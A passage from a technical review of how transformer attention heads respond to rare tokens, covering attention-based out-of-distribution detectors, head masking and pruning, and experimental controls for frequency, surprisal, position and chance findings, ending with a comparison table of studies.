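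In the copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, largely the same connections copied common and rare tokens, which fits this account. But the experiments tested whole circuits and did not isolate induction heads.

Baker and colleagues provide evidence from natural text, using pairs of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text. They excluded pairs whose second token follows the first more than 5% of the time, which makes it less likely that a head predicts the second token just because the pair is common.

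They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to the heads' susceptibilities. All the heads in a layer shared one pattern, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the known induction heads, and the earlier heads that supply them with information, which favored repeated pairs, from all the other heads, which tended to suppress them. The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined.

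Real induction heads may work less well on some unusual inputs. They rely on earlier heads to pass along the identity of the preceding token, which could fail if that token is under-trained. Attention as a whole also changes on random text, where Maiorca and colleagues found less agreement between models than on real text.

### Using attention maps to recognize unfamiliar text

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an input differs too much from the text a model is meant to handle. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) built one from the attention maps of all 144 heads in BERT and described it in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*.

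They turned each attention map into a graph with tokens as points. The distance between two tokens was 1 minus the larger of the two attention weights between them, so tokens with strong attention were close together. They then connected the points in order of distance and recorded when separate groups merged and when loops appeared and disappeared. They summarized each head's graph in 12 numbers and measured how far a new text's numbers were from those of familiar texts.

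The familiar texts were politics and entertainment articles from the news site HuffPost. As a baseline, the researchers used BERT's final vector for the symbol at the start of the text. The table gives the AUROC for scores based on distance to nearby familiar examples. Fine-tuning means they first trained BERT further to distinguish the two news categories.

| Unfamiliar text | Attention maps | Final vector | Attention maps, fine-tuned | Final vector, fine-tuned |
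|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.958 | 0.771 |
| News from CNN and the Daily Mail | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.551 | 0.947 |
| Business news from HuffPost | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.884 |

The detector used attention maps to flag unfamiliar text, and it worked very well on film reviews but was little better than chance on other news. Pollano and colleagues concluded that the maps reflect the structure of a text more than its meaning. The reviews flagged most confidently included one with long runs of dots and another with asterisks between its words. The CNN and Daily Mail texts resembled the familiar articles in length and sentence structure, even when their subjects were unrelated. Longer texts produce graphs with more points, so length could explain some of the success on reviews. A comparison with a detector based on length alone would help test this.

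*The Topological BERT* (2022), which used similar graphs to classify texts, reports that a classifier could use only ten of BERT's 144 heads with no loss of accuracy. Most of those ten attended mainly to the separator, a token from which BERT takes little information, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. A largely dormant head can therefore still be informative to a classifier, because the amount of attention it gives to other tokens varies from text to text.

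### Switching off heads to improve detection

Other researchers have improved detection by switching off heads. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification*, Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues (2024) used LayoutLMv3, a transformer that processes a page's text and appearance. After training it to classify documents, they created random masks that each switched off some of its heads. They kept the masks that made new documents of familiar types most similar to the training documents, then averaged the model's representations under those masks.

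They tested the method on two document collections, Tobacco3482 and FinanceDocs. In some tests, they left one type of document out of training and treated it as unfamiliar. In the cross-dataset tests, they trained on one collection and treated the other as unfamiliar. The table shows the results for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features normally vary together. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar documents that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

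| Test | AUROC, all heads | AUROC, with masks | Missed, all heads | Missed, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco3482, advertisements unfamiliar | 0.976 | 0.985 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| FinanceDocs, résumés unfamiliar | 0.977 | 0.978 | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| Tobacco3482, cross-dataset | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| FinanceDocs, cross-dataset | 0.898 | 0.892 | 54.1% | 52.2% |

Masking helped most clearly on advertisements, where it halved the share of missed documents. The AUROC fell slightly in the FinanceDocs cross-dataset test, both with this detector and with one based on nearest neighbors, although Constantinou and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Several of the other differences are smaller than the variation between the five training runs.

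This procedure is also unlikely to identify a head that detects unfamiliar documents, because the researchers chose the masks using only familiar ones. A head that responds only to unfamiliar documents would be inactive during selection. Masking it would hardly change the similarity scores, so chance would largely determine whether it was kept. The method favors heads that represent familiar documents consistently.

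Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, used unfamiliar examples when choosing which heads to remove. They trained BERT to classify sentences as positive or negative and removed half of its heads by different methods. One method estimates which heads matter least to the model's normal performance. Another is based on both accuracy and how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs. They also combined three differently pruned copies into one model.

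| Version of BERT | Heads per layer | AUROC | Unfamiliar texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 12 | 0.702 | 70.6% |
| Pruned for normal performance | 6 | 0.710 | 68.6% |
| Pruned for accuracy and detection | 6 | 0.750 | 56.2% |
| Three copies pruned for accuracy and detection | 3 × 6 | 0.776 | 55.1% |

All four versions classified between 92.4% and 92.8% of ordinary sentences correctly. The two models with six heads per layer keep different heads, so the choice of heads appears to matter for detection even when it hardly affects accuracy. The effect can be larger without further training. In an image classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, pruning for normal performance lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.674, while pruning with detection in mind raised it to 0.769.

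Gabetni and colleagues also report that some heads are highly specialized for estimating uncertainty and that removing them is especially harmful. Such a head need not respond to unfamiliar text. Suppose a head attends to words such as "dreadful" and "delightful", which make the model confident about a film review. A recipe contains few such words, so the model is less confident about it. Removing the head would reduce the difference in confidence between reviews and recipes, even though the head responds only to emotional words.

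Some newer detectors do not depend on the model's existing heads. *AP-OOD* (2026) learns a separate attention step to combine information from individual tokens, and reports better out-of-distribution detection in summarization and translation. This is evidence that the token vectors contain information useful for detection, but it does not identify a head in the original model that responds to unfamiliar text.

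### Why a useful head need not be a detector

Whether an input counts as unusual depends on the sample of familiar text that the developers chose. Suppose the code head in Llama 2 is active on 95% of code samples and 5% of encyclopedia articles. A service that handles only encyclopedia articles could treat activity in this head as a warning, which would catch 95% of code and falsely flag 5% of articles. A service that handles only code could treat inactivity as a warning, with the same detection and false alarm rates. The head responds to each text in the same way in both services.

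The detectors built by Pollano's and Constantinou's teams likewise take measurements from the heads on each input and determine whether they are unusual by comparing them with measurements from familiar examples. Classifiers that use attention to predict whether an answer is wrong work in a related way. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a classifier to predict errors using the largest sink scores from every head.

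*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines models that may or may not apply a rule about nested structure to new kinds of input. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow the rule, even when those patterns did not implement it.

Researchers could test a head suspected of detecting unfamiliar input by giving the model several unrelated kinds of unfamiliar text, such as a new language, shuffled sentences and an invented programming language. A head that detects unfamiliarity should respond to all of them. If the researchers then trained the model further on the invented programming language until that language became familiar, the head's response to it should fade while its response to the others remained. A head that responds to the structure of code would probably stay active on the invented language even after this training.

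## Telling rarity apart from frequency, position and other properties

A frequency-tracking head is one whose attention depends only on how often each token occurred in training. In the power law described earlier, the constant a can be positive or negative, so these heads range from "common-token heads" to "rare-token heads". A rare-token head of this kind applies the same rule to all tokens, so its attention rises by the same factor when frequency falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 as when it falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

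To show that a head responds to unfamiliarity itself, researchers need cases in which unfamiliarity varies while frequency stays the same. The head would have to respond differently to two equally frequent tokens, or to the same token in two texts.

### Crossing frequency with expectation

A two-by-two design can separate frequency from surprisal. Researchers would put a common token, such as "salt", and a rare one, such as "coriander", in contexts where the model assigns each a high probability, such as a list of spices, and in contexts where it assigns each a low probability, such as "She parked the". Even in a recipe, "coriander" is usually less likely than "salt", so the researchers would have to adjust the contexts until both words had about the same surprisal within each condition, for example 2 nats in the high-probability contexts and 12 nats in the low-probability ones.

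Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to expected common words, 7% to unexpected common words, 11% to expected rare words and 13% to unexpected rare words. Rarity adds 6 percentage points whether a word is expected or unexpected, and being unexpected adds 2 points whether the word is common or rare. A researcher who compared only expected common words with unexpected rare ones would find a difference of 8 points and might attribute all of it to rarity.

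Adding repeated words, misspellings and under-trained tokens extends the design to a third kind of head. The table shows how three hypothetical heads would behave. The frequency head attends to tokens that were rare in training, the surprisal head to tokens that the model gave a low probability in their context, and the novelty head to words that appeared neither in training nor earlier in the text.

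| Word | Frequency head | Surprisal head | Novelty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, expected | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Common, unexpected | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Rare, expected | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Rare, unexpected | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Rare, repeated until expected | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Misspelling made of common tokens | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| The same misspelling, repeated until expected | Weak | Weak | Weak |
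| Under-trained token, first occurrence | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The four basic combinations contain only words familiar to the model, so they cannot identify a head that responds to novelty. A misspelling can distinguish such a head from one that responds to frequency, and an unexpected common word can distinguish it from one that responds to surprisal.

All three heads would respond to under-trained tokens, so a reaction to glitch tokens, such as the one GlitchProber uses, fits any of the three explanations. It could also be an accidental response to an untrained vector. Repeating the token would help distinguish a surprisal head from a novelty head. Under-trained tokens remain improbable even in repetitive prompts, so a surprisal head should keep responding, while a novelty head should stop.

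A head's layer also limits what it can respond to. In the first layer, the key for "coriander" depends only on the token and its position, so at a given position it is the same in a recipe and in a sentence about parking. A first-layer head could respond to an unlikely pair of tokens, because its attention score compares a query with a key, but that score does not depend on the other tokens in the context. The rare-words head in translation encoders is in the first layer, so it cannot track surprisal in general. It could still respond to another fixed property of tokens that correlates with frequency.

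### Position

English sentences often end with a noun and a period, so the rarest token is often second to last. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rarest token is second to last in 40% of eight-token sentences. A head that always attends to that position would find the rarest token 40% of the time without any information about frequency. Picking a position at random would find it 12.5% of the time, so the head would appear to do more than three times as well as chance.

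Voita and colleagues reported 66% for their subtitle model, which would still exceed this baseline by 26 percentage points. They did not report the real baseline, which could be higher or lower. Researchers could calculate the real baseline by counting where the rarest token falls in the test sentences.

A stronger test moves the same word to a different position. "The monastery was hard to find" and "It was hard to find the monastery" put "monastery" near opposite ends of the sentence. A frequency head should attend to "monastery" in both versions, while a positional head should attend to the same position whichever word is there. In a decoder, researchers would also have to measure attention from a position that comes after the word in both versions, such as the first word of the next sentence.

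*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses this approach to study heads that attend to clues about an ambiguous word. It changed the distance between the clue and the ambiguous word with phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb". In Pythia-410M, several heads still attended to the clue, and this attention developed during training much as it had with the original phrases. The same approach would work for rare words.

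Kamoda and colleagues found that the vector for the first position in GPT-2 has an exceptionally high variance. Without normalization, the position score for the first token is negative. Normalization divides this score by a large number, which brings it close to zero and therefore above the more negative scores of other tokens. A rare name at the start of a text could therefore receive extra attention simply because it comes first.

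They also found that scores from the last of GPT-2's 1,024 positions are flat, unlike those from the positions just before it. They suspect the model learned little about how to use this position during training. A head could therefore behave oddly at an under-trained position even if every token in the text is common.

### Word class, length and splitting

A head that favors nouns can seem to favor rare words. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) describes a head that gave nouns 43% of its attention, compared with an average of 21% over all heads. The five heads that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three layers. Correlating attention with frequency across all words would probably flag some of these heads as favoring rare words.

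Comparing words within a class would help to identify frequency heads. Such a head should attend more to "coriander" than to "salt" and more to "monk" than to "man", whereas a head that treats all nouns alike should show no difference. Comparing queries within a class would help too. In the 2019 paper, the ten heads that most specialized in attention from punctuation were all in the last six layers. Punctuation marks are very common tokens, so these heads could seem to treat common queries differently.

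*Start Making Sense(s)* also tested whether a head's attention depends on word class. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads that attended to verb clues, such as "swung" in "He swung the bat", were almost entirely different from those that attended to noun clues. In Pythia-410M, some heads attended to both, although they seemed to attend more to nouns. A test on nouns alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

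Matched pairs can control for several properties at once. *No Clustering, No Routing* matched rare and common tokens by length, word class and rough position, but the number of tokens per word is harder to match. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well models judge grammar in sentences with common or very rare words. Both sets of sentences had similar numbers of words, but the tokenizers split those with rare words into more tokens. Only 20.7% of the pairs had the same number of tokens, and in those pairs accuracy was still 2.7 percentage points lower on average with rare words.

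The remaining pairs may not be typical, because most rare words don't have their own token. *FreqBLiMP* therefore treats the matched analysis as a robustness check rather than a controlled estimate of the effect of frequency. A study of heads would face the same choice between a small matched sample and a larger one in which rare words are also more often split into several tokens. The control text used to find typo heads avoids this problem by splitting correctly spelled words, but this creates unusual token sequences.

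### Regression on new text

Regression can use all the words in a text instead of a small matched set. Attention weights are awkward to predict directly because the softmax makes each one depend on all the others. Their logarithms are easier to work with. For attention from token i to token j, a researcher could fit:

log a(i, j) = αᵢ + β · (−log fⱼ) + γ · surprisalⱼ + other properties + error

Each attending token has its own constant αᵢ, which absorbs the softmax denominator. The other properties would include distance, word class, word length and the number of tokens in the word. The coefficient β then estimates the constant a in the power law for tokens with the same values of the other properties in the regression.

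Maiorca and colleagues tested whether the regression generalizes to new text by dividing 550 documents into five groups and predicting the attention in each group from a regression fitted to the other four. Keeping each document whole matters because names and topics recur within it, so a regression fitted to part of a document could predict the rest too easily. Fitting a separate regression to each head, instead of one to the sum over all heads, would directly test whether individual heads track frequency.

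The regression works poorly if frequency and surprisal are strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between two predictors makes the variance of each estimated coefficient about 1.3 times what it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.95 makes it about 10 times. Momen and Zarrieß found a correlation this high early in the training of the smallest Pythia model, so a regression could hardly separate frequency from surprisal at that stage.

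### What random tokens can and cannot control for

Researchers often use sequences of random tokens to find positional heads. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) averages each head's attention to the previous token over such sequences to identify the clearest previous-token head. Random sequences contain no grammatical relations, and any token can appear in any position, so a head cannot use syntax to find the rarest token. But tokens still carry some information about word class, since "coriander" is usually a noun and "the" an article.

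However, sampling evenly from the vocabulary produces far too many rare tokens. The table shows how tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 would be distributed in ordinary text that follows Zipf's law and in a random sequence.

| Tokens | Share of ordinary text | Share of an evenly sampled sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 most common | 60% | 1% |
| The rarer half of the vocabulary | 6% | 50% |

The random sequence contains almost no common tokens, so it offers little contrast between rare and common keys. It also contains more under-trained tokens than ordinary text does. A head's behavior on it could therefore be a response to rare tokens, under-trained vectors or meaningless text.

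Sampling tokens in proportion to their training frequency restores the contrast but makes frequency hard to separate from surprisal. The context in these random sequences contains no useful information, so the best possible prediction for each token is its overall frequency f, which gives a surprisal of −log f. Real models are trained on ordinary text, so their surprisal would not match this value exactly. Random sequences are still good for ruling out syntax.

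### First occurrences and sinks

A head that attends more to the first occurrence of each word can appear to respond to rarity, because most occurrences of a common word in a long text are repetitions, while a rare word may occur only once. Suppose a head gives the first occurrence of any word 2 units of attention and each later occurrence 1 unit. If "the" appears 50 times in a text, it receives an average of 1.02 units per occurrence, while a name that appears once receives 2. This difference arises even though the head does not respond to how often a word appeared in training.

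To test whether a head responds to rarity or to repetition, researchers could mention a rare word twice and compare the two occurrences, and also compare the rare word with a common content word that appears only once. A frequency head should respond equally to both occurrences of the rare word after controlling for distance. Induction heads and heads that attend to copies of the current token should respond to the repetition.

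Attention sinks make small differences in attention between the other tokens hard to interpret. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink, 3% to a rare word and 2% to everything else. If the analysis leaves out the sink, the rare word receives 60% of the remaining attention. That figure is correct, but it exaggerates how much the word can affect the head's output.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this tendency with a sink score, the average attention that all tokens give to the start-of-text token. The researchers switched off one head at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Switching off a head with a high sink score consistently had little effect on results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

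*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest causal effects behaved like sinks, especially early in training. The researchers measured each head's effect by replacing its attention pattern with the pattern from a later stage of training and recording the change in the probability of the correct token. The two results may differ because of the intervention, since giving an active head a sink-like pattern would silence it, whereas removing an already silent head changes little.

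The researchers first excluded heads in which every token gave its largest weight to the first position, but this missed heads that were still turning into attention sinks. They therefore excluded any head in which attention to the first position rose for every token between the two stages of training. A study of how rare-word heads develop would need a similar check, because a growing sink can reduce attention to a rare word even if the word's own score stays the same.

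### Weights, keys and values

An analysis of the weights avoids many of these problems because it uses no text. Kamoda and colleagues correlated token frequency with the context-independent score that GPT-2's first-layer heads give each token, so word order, repetition and sentence structure could not affect the result. Other fixed properties of tokens, including their length and usual word class, could still have influenced the correlation.

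A partial correlation can remove the effect of such a property. If r(c, f) is the correlation between the context-free score and frequency, and l is token length, the correlation after removing length is:

r(c, f | l) = [r(c, f) − r(c, l) · r(f, l)] / √[(1 − r(c, l)²)(1 − r(f, l)²)]

If length had a correlation of 0.5 with the score and −0.4 with frequency, controlling for length would change the correlation that Kamoda and colleagues reported for head 7 from −0.68 to −0.60, and the one they reported for head 1 from −0.31 to −0.14. These length correlations are invented, but they show how the same confound could leave one result nearly unchanged and explain more than half of another.

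To find out whether a head uses frequency information, researchers can change the key and leave everything else alone. Replacing the key of "coriander" with that of "salt" would be a simple way to do this, but it would also change any information about meaning and word length. A more precise method is to find a direction w in the token vectors that predicts log frequency, and then change the vector x that the head uses to calculate the key:

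x′ = x + δ · w / ‖w‖²

This changes the predicted log frequency by δ, so δ = 4.6 makes the predicted frequency about 100 times higher. If the head tracks frequency with a = 0.5, attention to the token relative to others should fall to about a tenth. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. The query and the value stay the same, so the test isolates the effect on where the head attends.

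The length of the copied vector can also depend on frequency, so it needs its own measurement. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT this length typically varied by about 22% around the head's average. Reporting attention weights and vector lengths separately would show whether the head attends more to rare words, copies more from them, or both.

### Switching off the head

Even when controls show that a head attends to words because they are rare, that attention might not affect the model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews an experiment by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention weights produced identical predictions. It also reports that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused serious failures. These results are the main reason to test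 heads by switching them off instead of relying on their attention patterns.

Removing any head may make a model worse, so the test needs a baseline. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses two baselines in a study of heads that pass on position information. Removing the 20 directions that contained most of the position information in these heads' output raised the model's loss by 0.0117 nats. Removing the same directions from other heads raised it by 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011 nats.

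They then broke down the change in loss by type of target token. Loss rose by 0.028 nats on tokens inside numbers and 0.016 on tokens that begin a word, but fell by 0.006 on the later pieces of words. This suggests that the heads help the model continue sequences and are not needed for joining word pieces. A similar breakdown by token frequency would show whether a candidate head mainly helps the model predict rare tokens.

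Rare targets have a higher loss to begin with, so removing almost any head may harm them more. Suppose removing the candidate head raises the loss by 0.10 nats on rare targets and 0.02 on common ones, while removing a typical random head raises it by 0.05 and 0.02. The part specific to the candidate is then:

(0.10 − 0.02) − (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.05 nats

A baseline needs more than one random head. If the candidate head were no different from 19 randomly chosen heads, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest difference. The random heads should come from the same layer as the candidate where possible, because heads in different layers can have very different effects. The test text must also suit the head. For example, one head in Llama 2 is active on code and dormant on encyclopedia articles, so it would seem unimportant if tested only on articles.

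A function can also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* separates a model's weights into smaller components and describes one component of the query weights that affects several heads. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. If attention to rare words also depended on a component shared by several heads, switching off heads one at a time could miss it.

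### Chance findings among many heads

A search through many heads will usually find some that appear to respond to rarity. Suppose none of BERT's 144 heads responds to frequency, and researchers test each one at the 5% significance level. They should expect about seven false positives (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be more than 99.9%. In a model with 1,024 heads, they should expect about 51 false positives.

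A stricter threshold of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, would keep the probability of any false positive across BERT's 144 heads below 5%. Researchers could instead choose candidate heads using one set of texts and test only those heads on another. Both methods require a valid significance test for each head. Treating every token as an independent observation would make the results look too certain, because tokens in the same document share a topic and often repeat.

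*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several methods for explaining neural networks, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions.

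Researchers looking for rare-word heads could run their whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model. Its token vectors would contain nothing learned from word frequency, so any rare-word head found there would be due to chance or to other features of the test, such as where rare words appear in the text. This control cannot rule out heads that learned to respond to word class or to words being split into several tokens, because those heads would appear only after training.

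Repeating the measurement in other models is another way to check a rarity effect. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much each token's vector in BERT takes from other tokens instead of from itself. Common words took more from other tokens than rare words did. This difference was greater in a larger BERT model, but it disappeared or reversed in four smaller ones. It was the only one of the paper's main results that did not hold across model sizes.

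The random seed used in training can also affect a model's attention profile. Maiorca and colleagues compared Pythia models of the same size that differed only in their seed. Each 410-million-parameter model's profile had a correlation of 0.94 with the average of nine others, compared with 0.78 for 14-million-parameter models. These profiles sum over all heads, so individual heads could vary more.

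### The rare-token head in GPT-Neo

Stoehr and colleagues give the clearest report of a rare-token head in a decoder, and their work shows why these controls matter. They studied how GPT-Neo 125M memorizes paragraphs from its training text. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and counted the paragraph as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly, which it did for 442 of the 13,450 paragraphs.

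The researchers used gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, to pick out the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1. They then examined this head's attention from the first generated token to the 50 tokens before it. The head attended to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended to punctuation and common function words.

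They ranked the 50 tokens of each paragraph from rarest to most common and added up the attention at each rank across paragraphs. The correlation of −0.97 appears to compare the ranks with these totals, not with attention to individual tokens. Adding up attention over many paragraphs cancels out most of the variation between tokens, so it can turn a weak tendency into a nearly perfect correlation. If the correlation for individual tokens were −0.2, the totals over 500 paragraphs would have a correlation of about −0.98, assuming the remaining variation was random.

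The ranking method may also affect the result. Tokens with the same frequency share a rank, so a paragraph with repeated tokens may have none at the highest ranks. Those ranks then receive no attention from any head, which could make even a head with no preference seem to favor rare tokens. But this would affect all the heads in the layer, and head 2 had the strongest correlation with rarity. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would show how large the effect is.

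Measuring attention from one fixed position avoids a decoder's bias towards early tokens. But Stoehr and colleagues did not control for word class or distance, and "Subscribe" and "Washington" are content words as well as fairly rare tokens. The paragraphs were also unusual because many were standard notices that appear repeatedly on websites.

The causal evidence is mixed. When the single word "email" in one memorized paragraph was replaced with a random token, the model reproduced 45 fewer tokens correctly, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the part it had to generate. One distinctive word can therefore be essential to recalling a paragraph, but this does not show that head 2 is responsible. When the researchers copied internal activity between the original and altered paragraphs, the results pointed to other components. The researchers hypothesize that the model may identify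 a paragraph by its combination of rare words.

### How the main studies compare

A convincing study would measure how much individual heads attend to rare tokens, separate frequency from surprisal and novelty, and control for position, word class and how words are split into tokens. It would also compare the effect of switching off the head with the effect of switching off each of many random heads, and repeat the result in several models. No published study seems to do all of this.

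The findings of Lu and colleagues have the strongest causal support, but they come from one search model. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) used a different method on the same type of model and found many of the heads that match words in the query with words in the document. This supports part of Lu and colleagues' account but does not replicate their finding about heads that attend to rare query words. Puccetti and colleagues found a link between frequency-related outlier dimensions and attention in both BERT and RoBERTa, but it concerns tokens that nearly all other tokens attend to, and these are often common tokens.

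The table compares the main studies. "Rare token as" also covers misspelled words, glitch tokens and unknown names where a study examined those instead.

| Study | Rare token as | Main controls | Causal test of heads | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Key | Excludes sentences with only very common tokens | Pruning, but not of the rare-words head alone | 4 translation models |
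| Kobayashi and colleagues | Key | Vector length, punctuation and special symbols | None | BERT, averaged over heads |
| Kamoda and colleagues | Key | Position and context | None | Smallest GPT-2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Key | None reported for the correlation with rarity | Copying head outputs between texts | 1 search model |
| Stoehr and colleagues | Key | Fixed attending position | Mixed evidence from gradients and copied activity | GPT-Neo 125M |
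| Maiorca and colleagues | Key | Position, word class, word form and surprisal | None | 67 decoders, summed over heads |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Probably target | Word class, length and rough position | Single heads compared with random heads | 2 decoders |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Key, query and target | Same copying task in every frequency band | Circuits tested across frequency bands | 5 Pythia models |
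| Tsuji and colleagues | Key and query | Number of tokens | Typo heads compared with one random set | 10 decoders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier token in the prompt | Same prompt for glitch and normal tokens | None | 3 decoders |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Key | Random steering direction | Steering changes attention to names | 3 decoders |
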